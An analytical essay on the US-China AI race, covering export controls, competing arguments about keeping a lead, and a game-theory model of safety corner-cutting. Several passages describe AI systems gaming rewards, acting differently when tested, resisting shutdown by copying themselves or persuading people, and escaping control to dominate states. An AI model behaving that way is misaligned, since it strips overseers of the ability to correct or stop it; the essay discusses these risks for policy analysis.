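# The AI race between the United States and China, and whether their leaders understand the risk of losing control

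## The competitors, and what is meant by control

In the AI race, companies in the United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, and each government helps its own country's companies. Most of these systems are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and other data and can now write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. Some developers hope to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Some expect superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, to come after AGI.

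Critics of the race fear that it rewards haste. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that countries racing to AGI would skimp on safety and could lose control of AI altogether. Others reply that letting the rival reach AGI first is the greater danger, or doubt that China is racing to AGI at all. Much of the dispute is about machines and companies, but the rest is about whether a small number of people in Washington and Beijing understand that they may lose control of AI by moving too fast.

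The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, as a name for AI in general, which can mislead. *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), from the American broadcaster VOA, follows this usage when it describes two Chinese companies as superintelligence developers. Neither has built a superintelligence in the older sense, which is the one that matters to the argument about control.

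### Who builds the models

Companies produced more than 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index. American developers made 59 of the notable models and Chinese developers made 35.

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the American frontier as largely a contest among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also making their own models. China has dozens of competitors. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, Moonshot, MiniMax and the phone maker Xiaomi all maintain families of models. Meituan, a food-delivery company, joined them in June 2026 with a model it trained entirely on Chinese chips. Many of these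 Chinese companies publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, while the leading American companies mostly keep their models closed.

The American companies are ahead, by six to seven months according to an Epoch AI comparison cited in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. They also earn far more. DonanımHaber's *Çinli yapay zekâlar kullanımda zirvedeler ama gelir üretmekte zorlanıyorlar* reports Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $105 billion a year as of September 2026, against about $11 billion for six leading Chinese developers combined.

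Companies within each country also compete with one another. According to Gul, Chinese companies compete as fiercely with each other as with foreign ones. A manager at Moonshot, for example, has to worry about Z.ai and Alibaba as well as companies in San Francisco. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with one another too. A good part of the pressure to hurry would therefore remain even without a foreign rival.

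### What the governments add

The US government spends far less on AI than private investors do. Federal agencies put about $20.4 billion into AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, while private investors put in $285.9 billion in 2025 alone, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026). The nearest thing to a state program is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. It directs the Department of Energy to speed up scientific discovery with AI.

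The Next Web (2026) puts private investment in Chinese AI at only $12.4 billion in 2025, but this excludes state support. Stanford HAI's *Economy* (2026) reports that government guidance funds, which invest public money in companies, put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI firms between 2000 and 2023. That averages less than $8 billion a year, so it narrows the gap with the United States without closing it. Local governments also provide subsidies and research parks. China has 85 AI supercomputers that are wholly or partly publicly owned, compared with North America's 41, but these counts don't reflect the machines' size, and private owners hold most of the world's large-scale AI computing power.

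Washington's chip policy helps the American side mainly by withholding chips from China. Nvidia, an American company, supplies over 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, and export controls restrict what it may sell to China. Chinese developers have worked around the controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centers abroad. A Commerce Department rule in force since November 19, 2026 now requires licenses for much of that trade. The rule affects Chinese developers unevenly. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows the industry, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centers, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems on its Ascend chips.

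The two governments have different kinds of rules for AI. Trump revoked the Biden administration's 2023 order on AI, which had required reporting on advanced models, and in December 2025 he signed another order aimed at limiting state AI laws. China requires developers to register public AI services with a regulator and to keep the services' answers within the Communist Party's limits.

Beijing does more than Washington to create customers for AI. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a campaign called AI+, which urges the whole economy to adopt the technology. State-owned companies and local governments hurried to install DeepSeek's models, partly to show that they were following the central government's wishes. In the United States, the Defense Department is the largest federal buyer, but all federal AI contracts and similar agreements came to only $810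 million in 2024, too little for a company with revenue in the tens of billions to depend on.

### Three meanings of "control"

People arguing about AI and China use the word "control" for at least three things, often in the same paragraph.

Human control is the ability of people to direct, correct and stop an AI system. Losing control of AI means that a system acts against its developers' wishes and the developers cannot reliably stop or correct it. Output control means rules on what an AI service may say or show the public. Political control is the power of a government or ruling party over the companies and people who build AI.

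The Chinese government has a great deal of control over its technology companies. Singer and Sheehan recount how, from 2020, officials suspended Ant Group's stock-market listing, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and in some cases took board seats at technology companies. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, provincial authorities reportedly began screening its potential investors, and some of its staff reportedly surrendered their passports. Washington does not control companies this closely, though it does decide which foreign customers an American chip company may serve.

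None of these kinds of control guarantees another. A chatbot that declines to discuss Taiwan shows that its developer has followed a rule about content, but this is very little evidence of whether the same model, working on a company's servers, would stop when told to. And a state that can order a company to shut down a system still depends on the company being able to do it.

Political control can help with human control, since a government that firmly controls its companies could enforce a pause. It can also make human control harder. Singer and Sheehan point out that Chinese developers once had fairly wide latitude to set their own frontier safety policies, and may now hesitate to depart from any norm the party seems to prefer.

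Chinese adds to the confusion because the word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security". In *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise says that AI safety means a system behaves as intended and causes no unintended harm, while AI security means protecting it from outside threats or misuse. *Anquan* also covers national security, as in the bilingual edition of the government's 2025 white paper on that subject (Foreign Languages Press, 2025).

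A draft national standard from 2024 shows the trouble this causes. Its official English title uses the phrase "security requirements" for generative AI. Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology used "safety" instead, in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Either word is a fair translation. The draft deals mainly with content the party finds objectionable, though an English reader who saw "safety" might expect a document about dangerous machines. An earlier technical document had at least included an instruction for developers to watch for models that could deceive people or copy themselves, but Bit Wise found that the drafters of the national standard had removed it.

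Analysts disagree about how much to read into *anquan*. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment took it as a sign that Chinese and foreign developers agree on the need to guard against catastrophic risks. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) disputes that reading. Ten of the signatories had also contributed to the government's content standards, so the pledge probably uses the word as the party does, with political security first. That is a good reason for suspicion but not conclusive, because a company can care about both forbidden topics and runaway systems. Singer and Sheehan acknowledge that "AI safety" in China largely meant content control until about 2022, when senior academics close to the government began to speak of losing human control as well. The word now covers both concerns, and only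 the details of a document, such as lists of banned keywords or tests for a model that copies itself, show which one its drafters had in mind.

### The control trade-off

Suppose a team is about to sell a robot that carries boxes around a warehouse. In ten thousand trial runs, the robot twice kept rolling for a few seconds after someone pressed the stop button, and nobody knows why. Another month of testing would probably find the cause. But a rival will release its own robot in three weeks, and the engineers who would look for the cause are due to start on the next model.

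A manager who ships anyway isn't necessarily foolish, since a month's delay is sure to lose ground to the rival and the fault may turn out to be trivial. The rival's schedule makes it more damaging to spend that month investigating the fault, but it doesn't change how dangerous the fault is.

The control trade-off is the choice between building a more capable system sooner and spending time and resources to make sure people can control it. Rendall and colleagues argue that AGI built without regard for safety is faster and easier to develop than safe AGI, and that a race would both shorten the time for safety research and draw resources away from it. Their argument is about incentives. Determining how far developers have actually cut safety research would require evidence about their conduct.

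The trade-off has limits, because a model that ignores instructions is a bad product, so some work on control has commercial value. The conflict is strongest over faults that customers would not notice, such as rare failures or behavior in situations that no test has covered. The robot example also understates the danger in one respect, since its maker can recall it, and the fear about very advanced AI is that a recall might not work.

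### Why a more capable system may be harder to control

Developers train a model rather than writing its behavior line by line. They do this in part by rewarding results that look like what they want, but the reward is only a stand-in for their real aim. Rendall and colleagues note that capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. They also cite evidence of systems that knowingly broke rules to get it, including the August 2026 reports on how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Making a system more capable does not by itself fix this, since it may then find loopholes it would have missed before.

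The result also becomes harder to check. Training rewards behavior, and many different goals could produce the same good behavior in training but different behavior afterward. Frontier models can now often detect when they are being tested, and they sometimes act differently as a result, so passing a test doesn't guarantee that a model will behave the same way in use.

Switching off an AI system would stop it from achieving almost any goal, so a system with the wrong goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it is neither malicious nor conscious. A weak system couldn't stop people from switching it off, but a much stronger one might copy itself elsewhere or persuade people to leave it on. Nobody knows how likely this is. Rendall and colleagues think the stakes justify precaution even for people who doubt the danger. They quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard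 to be extremely confident either that such systems pose a large existential risk or that they pose none.

### What it would mean for a leader to understand

A president, party chief or chief executive who understood the control trade-off would pass four tests:

1. The leader believes that advanced AI systems may escape human control.
2. The leader believes that haste makes this likelier.
3. The leader sees that an uncontrolled system is no prize for the country that builds it.
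4. The leader acts accordingly.

Someone can pass some of these tests and fail others. They might accept the danger but think it comes with the technology at any speed, so that slowing down would not help. Or they might accept that haste is dangerous but think of loss of control as an industrial accident, which would do local damage but not prevent a country from winning. Old arms races encourage that view, because a country that built a bomb first had a weapon under its control. Rendall and colleagues argue that superintelligence is different because, if it escapes control, "it might itself become the hierarch", with power over the state that made it.

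Whether leaders act accordingly is the hardest test to apply, because slowing down cannot be the only measure. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind a rival. Such officials might understand the machines well but judge that falling behind would be worse. A fairer test is whether, to preserve human control, a leader gives up time, money, freedom for favored companies, or part of a lead.

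Public statements are weak evidence of the beliefs in the first three tests, because they are easy to make and speakers have their own motives. Rendall and colleagues suspect that some Americans who promote the race story believe it, while others may be exaggerating the Chinese threat on purpose, and they note that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. Warning about AI can also serve a purpose, such as making a government look responsible abroad. In China, a speaker may also be repeating an approved line, in words that could refer to chatbots' political opinions rather than to loss of control. The absence of public statements is weak evidence too, and Rendall and colleagues qualify their judgment that China does not seem to be racing to superintelligence with "at any rate in public".

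Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* draws largely on speeches that Chinese experts gave in Chinese to Chinese audiences, and that were not promoted abroad. It argues that such speeches shape what the Chinese public expects of AI, whether or not the speakers are sincere. The speeches are therefore decent evidence about the climate in which leaders make decisions, but weaker evidence about what any leader privately believes.

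Conduct is better evidence, but it must also be interpreted carefully, because the same act can have several causes. Z.ai missed its November 2026 date for releasing its next flagship model. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites people who attributed the delay partly to American companies' success in stopping others from training models on their systems' answers, and who expected the new chip rule to delay the model further. Without that explanation, the delay might look like caution.

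## The case for staying ahead of China

Some of the Americans who most want to beat China also take loss of control seriously. They think a country needs a comfortable lead to be able to slow down at dangerous moments. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of this argument in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made a similar argument since 2024.

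### Why being first might matter so much

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to supply billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could advance military technology by decades in a few years. He compares the resulting advantage to the one the coalition held over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years more advanced, and it destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, and at least 20,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. Even nuclear weapons might not protect the country that fell behind, because swarms of tiny drones could find and sabotage them.

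The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one big enough for "complete world domination", as *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* explains. Amodei is more cautious. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), he wrote that if China could not get millions of advanced chips, the United States and its allies might for a while be the only countries with extremely powerful AI. Since AI can help build better AI, they might then turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

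There are good reasons to doubt that a lead would last. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, but every developed country has it today. A piece published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, is skeptical that a lead would bring a decisive advantage because China is behind, but not by years. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. But people who want to keep the lead don't need to be certain that it would last, because even a modest chance that the winner dominates for good makes it matter a great deal who wins.

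Supporters of staying ahead think a victory for the Chinese Communist Party would be especially bad. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who may refuse to shoot. Aschenbrenner fears that obedient robots and AI surveillance would remove this check and make a dictatorship permanent. He says he doesn't know what the right values are, and he doesn't claim that Americans have them. He wants a world that can still notice and correct its mistakes. Rendall and colleagues think the fear of permanent dictatorship is reasonable, but add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a would-be dictator in the United States.

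### What a lead has to do with safety

The argument for winning so far doesn't depend on concern about losing control of AI. Aschenbrenner's distinctive claim is that the leader can "cash in" part of its lead to make AI safe. He imagines an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. The leader might pause for six months during this period to check that people could still trust and control the results, and might also move much of its computing power to research on making AI pursue the goals people intend. He thinks having a two-year lead rather than a two-month lead could decide whether this is possible.

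Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, adds that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models before testing them properly, and would make governments afraid to regulate. It also says Chinese developers are less careful than American ones. For example, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. This is a fair point about openness, but most of the test results Anthropic cites concern misuse, such as whether a model will help someone make a weapon, and are little evidence of whether developers could stop a model.

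The last part of the case is that a lead would help the United States negotiate. Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty between equals "fanciful", because each side would fear that the other was about to race ahead and win. He would rather have the United States get well ahead and then set the terms. His model is nuclear nonproliferation, in which Washington offered help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that accepted limits on weapons.

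Amodei described a similar idea in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which a coalition of democracies would gain "robust military superiority" and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its strategy. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls this strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to America's security interests. Anthropic still supports a version of the strategy, and says that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large.

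Washington has been more enthusiastic about getting ahead than about using the lead to be careful. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to get to AGI first. The Trump administration called its 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. Rendall and colleagues cite the plan as an example of how critics of AI regulation invoke the risk of losing ground to competitors. Here the lead is a reason for less caution, whereas in Aschenbrenner's argument it is meant to make caution possible.

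### How far ahead the United States is

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models lagged by about four months. In July the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, estimated a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks.

Each figure measures only part of the gap between the countries. Epoch's May estimate is evidence about China only because so many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. It leaves out China's closed models, and Anthropic says Chinese developers have begun to keep their best models closed, so China may be closer than the estimate suggests. The institute's estimate covers only hacking, and a country could be close behind in that but far behind in, say, scientific research.

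The American lead could also be larger than published figures suggest, since outsiders can't easily compare models that companies don't release publicly. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners.

Broader comparisons, such as Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months, give similar numbers. Anthropic said in May that the American lead was "at least several months". In January 2025 Amodei judged that the Chinese company DeepSeek had nearly matched American models 7 to 10 months older. These estimates use different methods, so they can't show whether the gap has grown or shrunk. But all are well short of the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes the United States can secure.

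The gap in computing power is bigger. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), Alexander estimates that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, which he thinks is worth one to two years. Yet Chinese models are only months behind. Anthropic attributes this to talented researchers, loopholes in the chip rules, and distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. If distillation matters as much as Anthropic says, American companies give away part of their lead whenever they release a new model.

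A lead in models may also be less useful than it looks. Alexander thinks China plans to accept being a little behind and deploy its models faster in factories, robots and drones. Anthropic also treats adoption at home and sales abroad as separate parts of the competition, and warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line.

### Do export controls work?

People who want to keep the lead rely mainly on export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and also restricts sales of the machines that make them. Amodei explains that models improve steadily as developers use more computing power to train them. He predicted in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips. The controls could therefore succeed even if smugglers got tens of thousands through. He argued that smugglers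 could hide a billion dollars' worth of chips, but not a hundred billion dollars' worth.

Washington has had to keep revising the rules. The 2022 controls still let Nvidia sell China the H800 chip, so the government banned that too in October 2023. The H20, which is less efficient for training models, was still legal in early 2025. Washington later loosened the controls by allowing sales of the H200 under certain conditions. The November 2026 rule tightened them again, this time for chips Chinese companies rent abroad.

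Controls on chip exports have larger stakes than almost anything else in AI policy. Alexander cites projections from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at its usual rate, it would add 10 times as much. If Washington allowed direct sales of advanced chips, it would add only about twice as much. Yet the government office responsible for stopping smuggling had only about $50 million a year for its work on chips.

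Critics reply that the controls spur China to make its own chips and to get more out of the ones it has. They can point to Meituan's use of Chinese chips and DeepSeek's work with Huawei. But Anthropic notes that Beijing began its big chip-making programs years before the controls. It cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. Executives at top Chinese AI companies also call the chip shortage a main constraint. Amodei doesn't think scarcity was the main reason for DeepSeek's inventiveness. He says the company reportedly had about 50,000 chips when it made its breakthrough, perhaps a third to a half of what a major American company had.

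Anthropic isn't neutral, since it competes with the Chinese companies, and Chinese executives have their own reasons to ask for more chips. Still, it would be strange for the companies to complain about a shortage that helped them. Alexander jokes that if scarcity makes an AI industry stronger, America should adopt safety rules a hundred times stricter than anyone has proposed. That isn't quite fair to the critics, because a foreign embargo can push a government to build its own chip industry, which domestic safety rules would not do.

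The chip controls probably slow China now, but also give it another reason to build a chip industry that would eventually make them useless. Alexander expects China to solve its chip shortage in the 2030s. If superintelligence arrives before then, the controls will have slowed China when it mattered, but if it arrives much later, the United States may already have lost its main advantage.

Chip controls also can't stop theft. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought security at American AI companies was so poor that China could steal their methods, or even the finished models. A lead of any length could vanish if that happened.

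### What a delay would use up

Suppose the American lead is four months. A company tests its new model and finds that the model sometimes hides its mistakes. The company spends two months working out why, while Chinese developers continue at full speed. The lead is now two months, which Aschenbrenner says would leave "no margin at all for safety".

His own example of caution was a six-month delay. With a four-month lead, that would put the United States two months behind. With a 12-month lead it would still be six months ahead, and with a 24-month lead, 18 months ahead. So the plan might work with the lead Anthropic wants, but not with the one the United States seems to have.

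This arithmetic is crude. The company could keep developing its next model while it tested this one, and if Chinese developers were learning from American models, a delayed release would slow them down too. But developers could make far more progress in a month during an intelligence explosion than in a month today, so a six-month delay might mean giving up as much progress as now takes years.

American models are four months ahead of Chinese ones, but an American company that stops might be only a few weeks ahead of another. If the second company doesn't stop, it will overtake the first with a system that nobody has tested as carefully. The United States would keep its lead over China, but the delay would have done very little for safety. Holding China back wouldn't prevent this, and only an agreement among the American companies or a rule that binds all of them would help.

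### Are safety rules cheap?

Alexander argues that such rules would barely affect the race. He looks at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. They mostly require the largest developers to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results to the government.

He estimates that the testing would cost a company about $25 million and that training a model like GPT-6 would cost at least $25 billion, so testing would add about 0.1 percent. People at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staffing and delay, and suggested 1 percent instead. He adds another 1 percent to cover what safety advocates might ask for next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. Together, these would reduce the American advantage in computing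 power from 10 times to about 9.8 times.

His figures can be converted into time. If a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth one to two years, and each doubling is worth the same amount of time, then the safety rules would shorten the American lead by three to six days. A fall from a tenfold to a twofold advantage, roughly what he fears from chip sales, would shorten it by 8 to 17 months. As Alexander says, it is therefore odd that some people who oppose safety rules for the sake of the race also want to sell China chips.

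He even thinks the rules might lengthen the lead. SB 53 makes companies report how they protect their models from theft, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle.

The best reply is *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, which accepts most of Alexander's points but not his conclusion. It argues that the burden of safety work is larger than its budget, because it also slows down everyone else at the company. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 percent, but it surely slows the business by more than that. Rules also tend to grow, as they did in finance after 2008 and in aviation after September 11, 2001. And if AI begins to improve itself, small losses of speed could matter a lot.

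The reply is right that budgets are a poor measure of delay. But Alexander's 1 percent was supposed to include delay, and the Facebook example doesn't measure it. Lawyers may slow Facebook down a great deal, or they may save it from expensive mistakes, as the reply acknowledges. The reply also concedes that most current proposals don't yet seem to seriously harm American competitiveness. Alexander's argument is more convincing for the rules that lawmakers were debating. Even if his estimate were ten times too low, the delay would be a month or two at most.

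Safety work could still cause a long delay, however. Alexander has estimated the cost of looking for a problem, and Aschenbrenner's six months are for fixing one. A company might run every required test for 1 percent of its budget, find something alarming, and then have to choose between a long delay and releasing the model anyway. No one can work out in advance how long the delay would be, because it depends on what the tests find and how hard it is to fix.

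### Would the leader slow down, and would China accept its terms?

A country with a large enough lead to slow down might still not do it. If every month of lead brings more military power, the country could use the time to gain power instead of working on safety. A president with a two-year lead might worry about spies or a secret Chinese project and decide that three years would be safer. Companies would also have reasons to continue, including the enormous sums they need to earn back. Still, American developers have paused some work over safety, and Amodei himself called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down. But the people who want a larger lead rarely say how large it must be before they would use it to slow down.

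Rendall and colleagues make a similar objection. Aschenbrenner assumed that Washington would want an international safety regime once it was ahead, but they say the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would have the right goals. If they are right, a longer lead would give the administration more time without giving it any reason to use that time for safety.

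They also think he assumed too much about China. His plan works only if the United States can reach superintelligence without China starting a war to prevent it. The United States must then either frighten China into accepting its terms or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government with bearable losses. They write that this "could be a tall order".

An attack is far from certain. Rendall and colleagues point out that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over apparently harmless research. China has also tolerated export controls for years without going to war. But states have sometimes fought to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, and the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The danger would be greatest if China could see an American intelligence explosion under way,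 which is also when Aschenbrenner wants the United States to be able to pause for six months.

Aschenbrenner's nuclear precedent doesn't settle the matter either. The United States negotiated the nonproliferation treaty with its main rival, the Soviet Union, which kept its own weapons. The countries that gave up the right to build a bomb were mostly much weaker. Aschenbrenner's proposal is harder to achieve because it requires the main rival to accept permanent inferiority in a technology that he says could defeat its nuclear forces. If superintelligence would be that powerful, it is hard to see why Beijing would agree.

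## The case that a race defeats whoever wins it

People who want to stay ahead of China think a long enough lead could reduce the danger of losing control of AI. Their critics think the race itself creates much of that danger, and that the winner would suffer along with everyone else. Rendall and colleagues name three ways a race could go badly for the United States: China could win, the race could start a war, or people could lose control of AI altogether, in which case it would hardly matter which country had built it.

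The first two risks are familiar from past arms races, though AI gives the risk of war a new form. Spies can count planes and missiles, but the military value of an AI system is harder to measure, and Rendall and colleagues worry that two governments could enter a crisis each believing it was the stronger. They also expect a race to encourage governments to automate nuclear decisions, which would leave leaders less time to think. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes opposing views on whether speed is dangerous. Sarah Kreps makes the case that faster development could steady relations between rivals, while Miles Brundage warns that unbridled competition invites disaster.

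### Turning the argument around

The most direct argument against racing starts from its supporters' own assumptions. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, enough to defeat even a nuclear power, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that if all this is true, racing is a terrible idea.

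One reason is that a race could lead to war, since Beijing would have a strong motive to attack an American project that might soon make China's nuclear weapons useless. Beijing might hold back if it didn't grasp what superintelligence could do, but then China wouldn't be racing either, and the United States would have no need to hurry. Washington might try to keep the project secret, but it would have to hide enormous data centers, their power supply and their staff. Or Beijing might hold back because it expected to win, which would mean a race so close that neither side had time for safety. If Chinese spies can steal the work, the United States won't keep its lead, and if they can't, China has more reason to attack.

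Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence is as powerful as supporters of racing think, loss of control would be both worse and more likely, though they take no position on how likely it is in general. It would be worse because a system that could overwhelm the Chinese military could overwhelm the American one too. It would be more likely because a decisive advantage requires AI far better than any rival's, and if AI improved gradually, China's systems would be too close behind. Such a lead is most plausible in an intelligence explosion, when engineers would have the least time to check whether their methods of control still worked.

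This second step has a gap, because a country could also get far ahead if something held its rival back, as export controls are meant to do. Katzke and Futerman reply that the rival would see a slow defeat coming and would steal the technology or attack. Theft is plausible, but an attack is less so, given China's patience with the chip controls.

The case also includes a danger that would remain even if the United States won and kept control of its system. Whoever ran that system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same advantage over other Americans that the country had over China. That would make a coup much easier, so a race meant to protect American democracy from China could end up destroying it.

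This argument works well against Aschenbrenner, who accepts both of Katzke and Futerman's starting assumptions. It is weaker against people who only want the United States to keep a general lead in technology, which Katzke and Futerman say was still the dominant view in American politics when they wrote. Those people needn't believe that any AI system will defeat a nuclear power. To persuade them, critics have to show that competition makes developers careless even when less is at stake.

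### A model of cutting corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of how this could happen. It works as follows:

1. There are n teams. Each has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. Each team's score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
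4. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The size of μ determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If μ is 1, the least capable team possible can match the most capable one by dropping every precaution while the other keeps all of them. If μ is much larger, skimping on safety helps a team very little.

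Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. This may be true of developers even if they know their own budgets and talents very well, because they may have no idea how hard it is to build the AI they want. Since every team is in the same position, all choose the same safety level, s. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Its own victory is worth s to it and a rival's is worth s(1 − e), so winning instead of losing gains it se. The expected gain from lowering safety is therefore εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which reduces its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal at the equilibrium,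 s = μ/(en).

If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), so the least capable teams take the most risk.

If every team knows every team's capability, all that matters is the gap, Δ, between the best team and the second-best. When the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can catch it only by dropping its own safety to s − Δ. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The two are equal when s = Δ/e, which is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it.

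Safety can never exceed 1, so each equation for the chance of disaster has two parts:

| What teams know | Safety chosen | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en) if μ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Only their own, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] if μ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)μⁿ] |
| Everyone's | Δ/e, for the leader | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] if μ < e; otherwise 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)μⁿ] |

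With two teams (n = 2), the greatest enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, teams that know nothing about capability each choose a safety level of 1/(1 × 2), or 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. The next table shows the result for this case and three variations, each of which changes one number.

| Case | Nobody's capability known | Only their own | Everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
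| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Half the enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Skill matters twice as much (μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Reducing enmity between teams always lowers the danger, and adding teams usually raises it. But when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams can slightly reduce the danger, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win against many opponents. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

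The surprising result is that teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' capability. A team that discovers it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that discovers a rival just behind it has a reason to hurry. This is a problem for the United States and China, because their companies publish benchmark scores every few weeks and can see roughly where they stand.

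The model also gives some support to Aschenbrenner's claim that a leader with a bigger lead can be more careful, since s = Δ/e. But by the same equation, halving the enmity increases safety as much as doubling the lead, and the things a country does to lengthen its lead, such as cutting off a rival's chips, may well increase the enmity.

These percentages depend on simplifying assumptions, so they aren't forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues assume that safety always costs speed, though some safety work makes a product better. Their teams all have the same enmity, choose their level of safety once, and can't sign agreements or steal from each other. The model covers teams that fear extinction far more than defeat (a low e), but not teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory (an e above 1). Finally, teams can choose how carefully to race, but they can't stay out of the race.

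### When restraint pays

Whether a country should stay out of the race depends on what kind of game the race is. The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* describes the popular view that "if we don't build it, then they will", and that it would be worse if they did. This view treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be happier if neither raced. Promises not to race are unreliable in such a game, because each side gains by breaking them.

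Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is a trust dilemma instead, in which each side wants to race if the other races but hold back if the other holds back. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than one-in-nine likely to do the same. Inspectors wouldn't have to catch every violation to make it that confident. However, this low threshold depends on the generous assumption that joint restraint is five times as good as racing alone.

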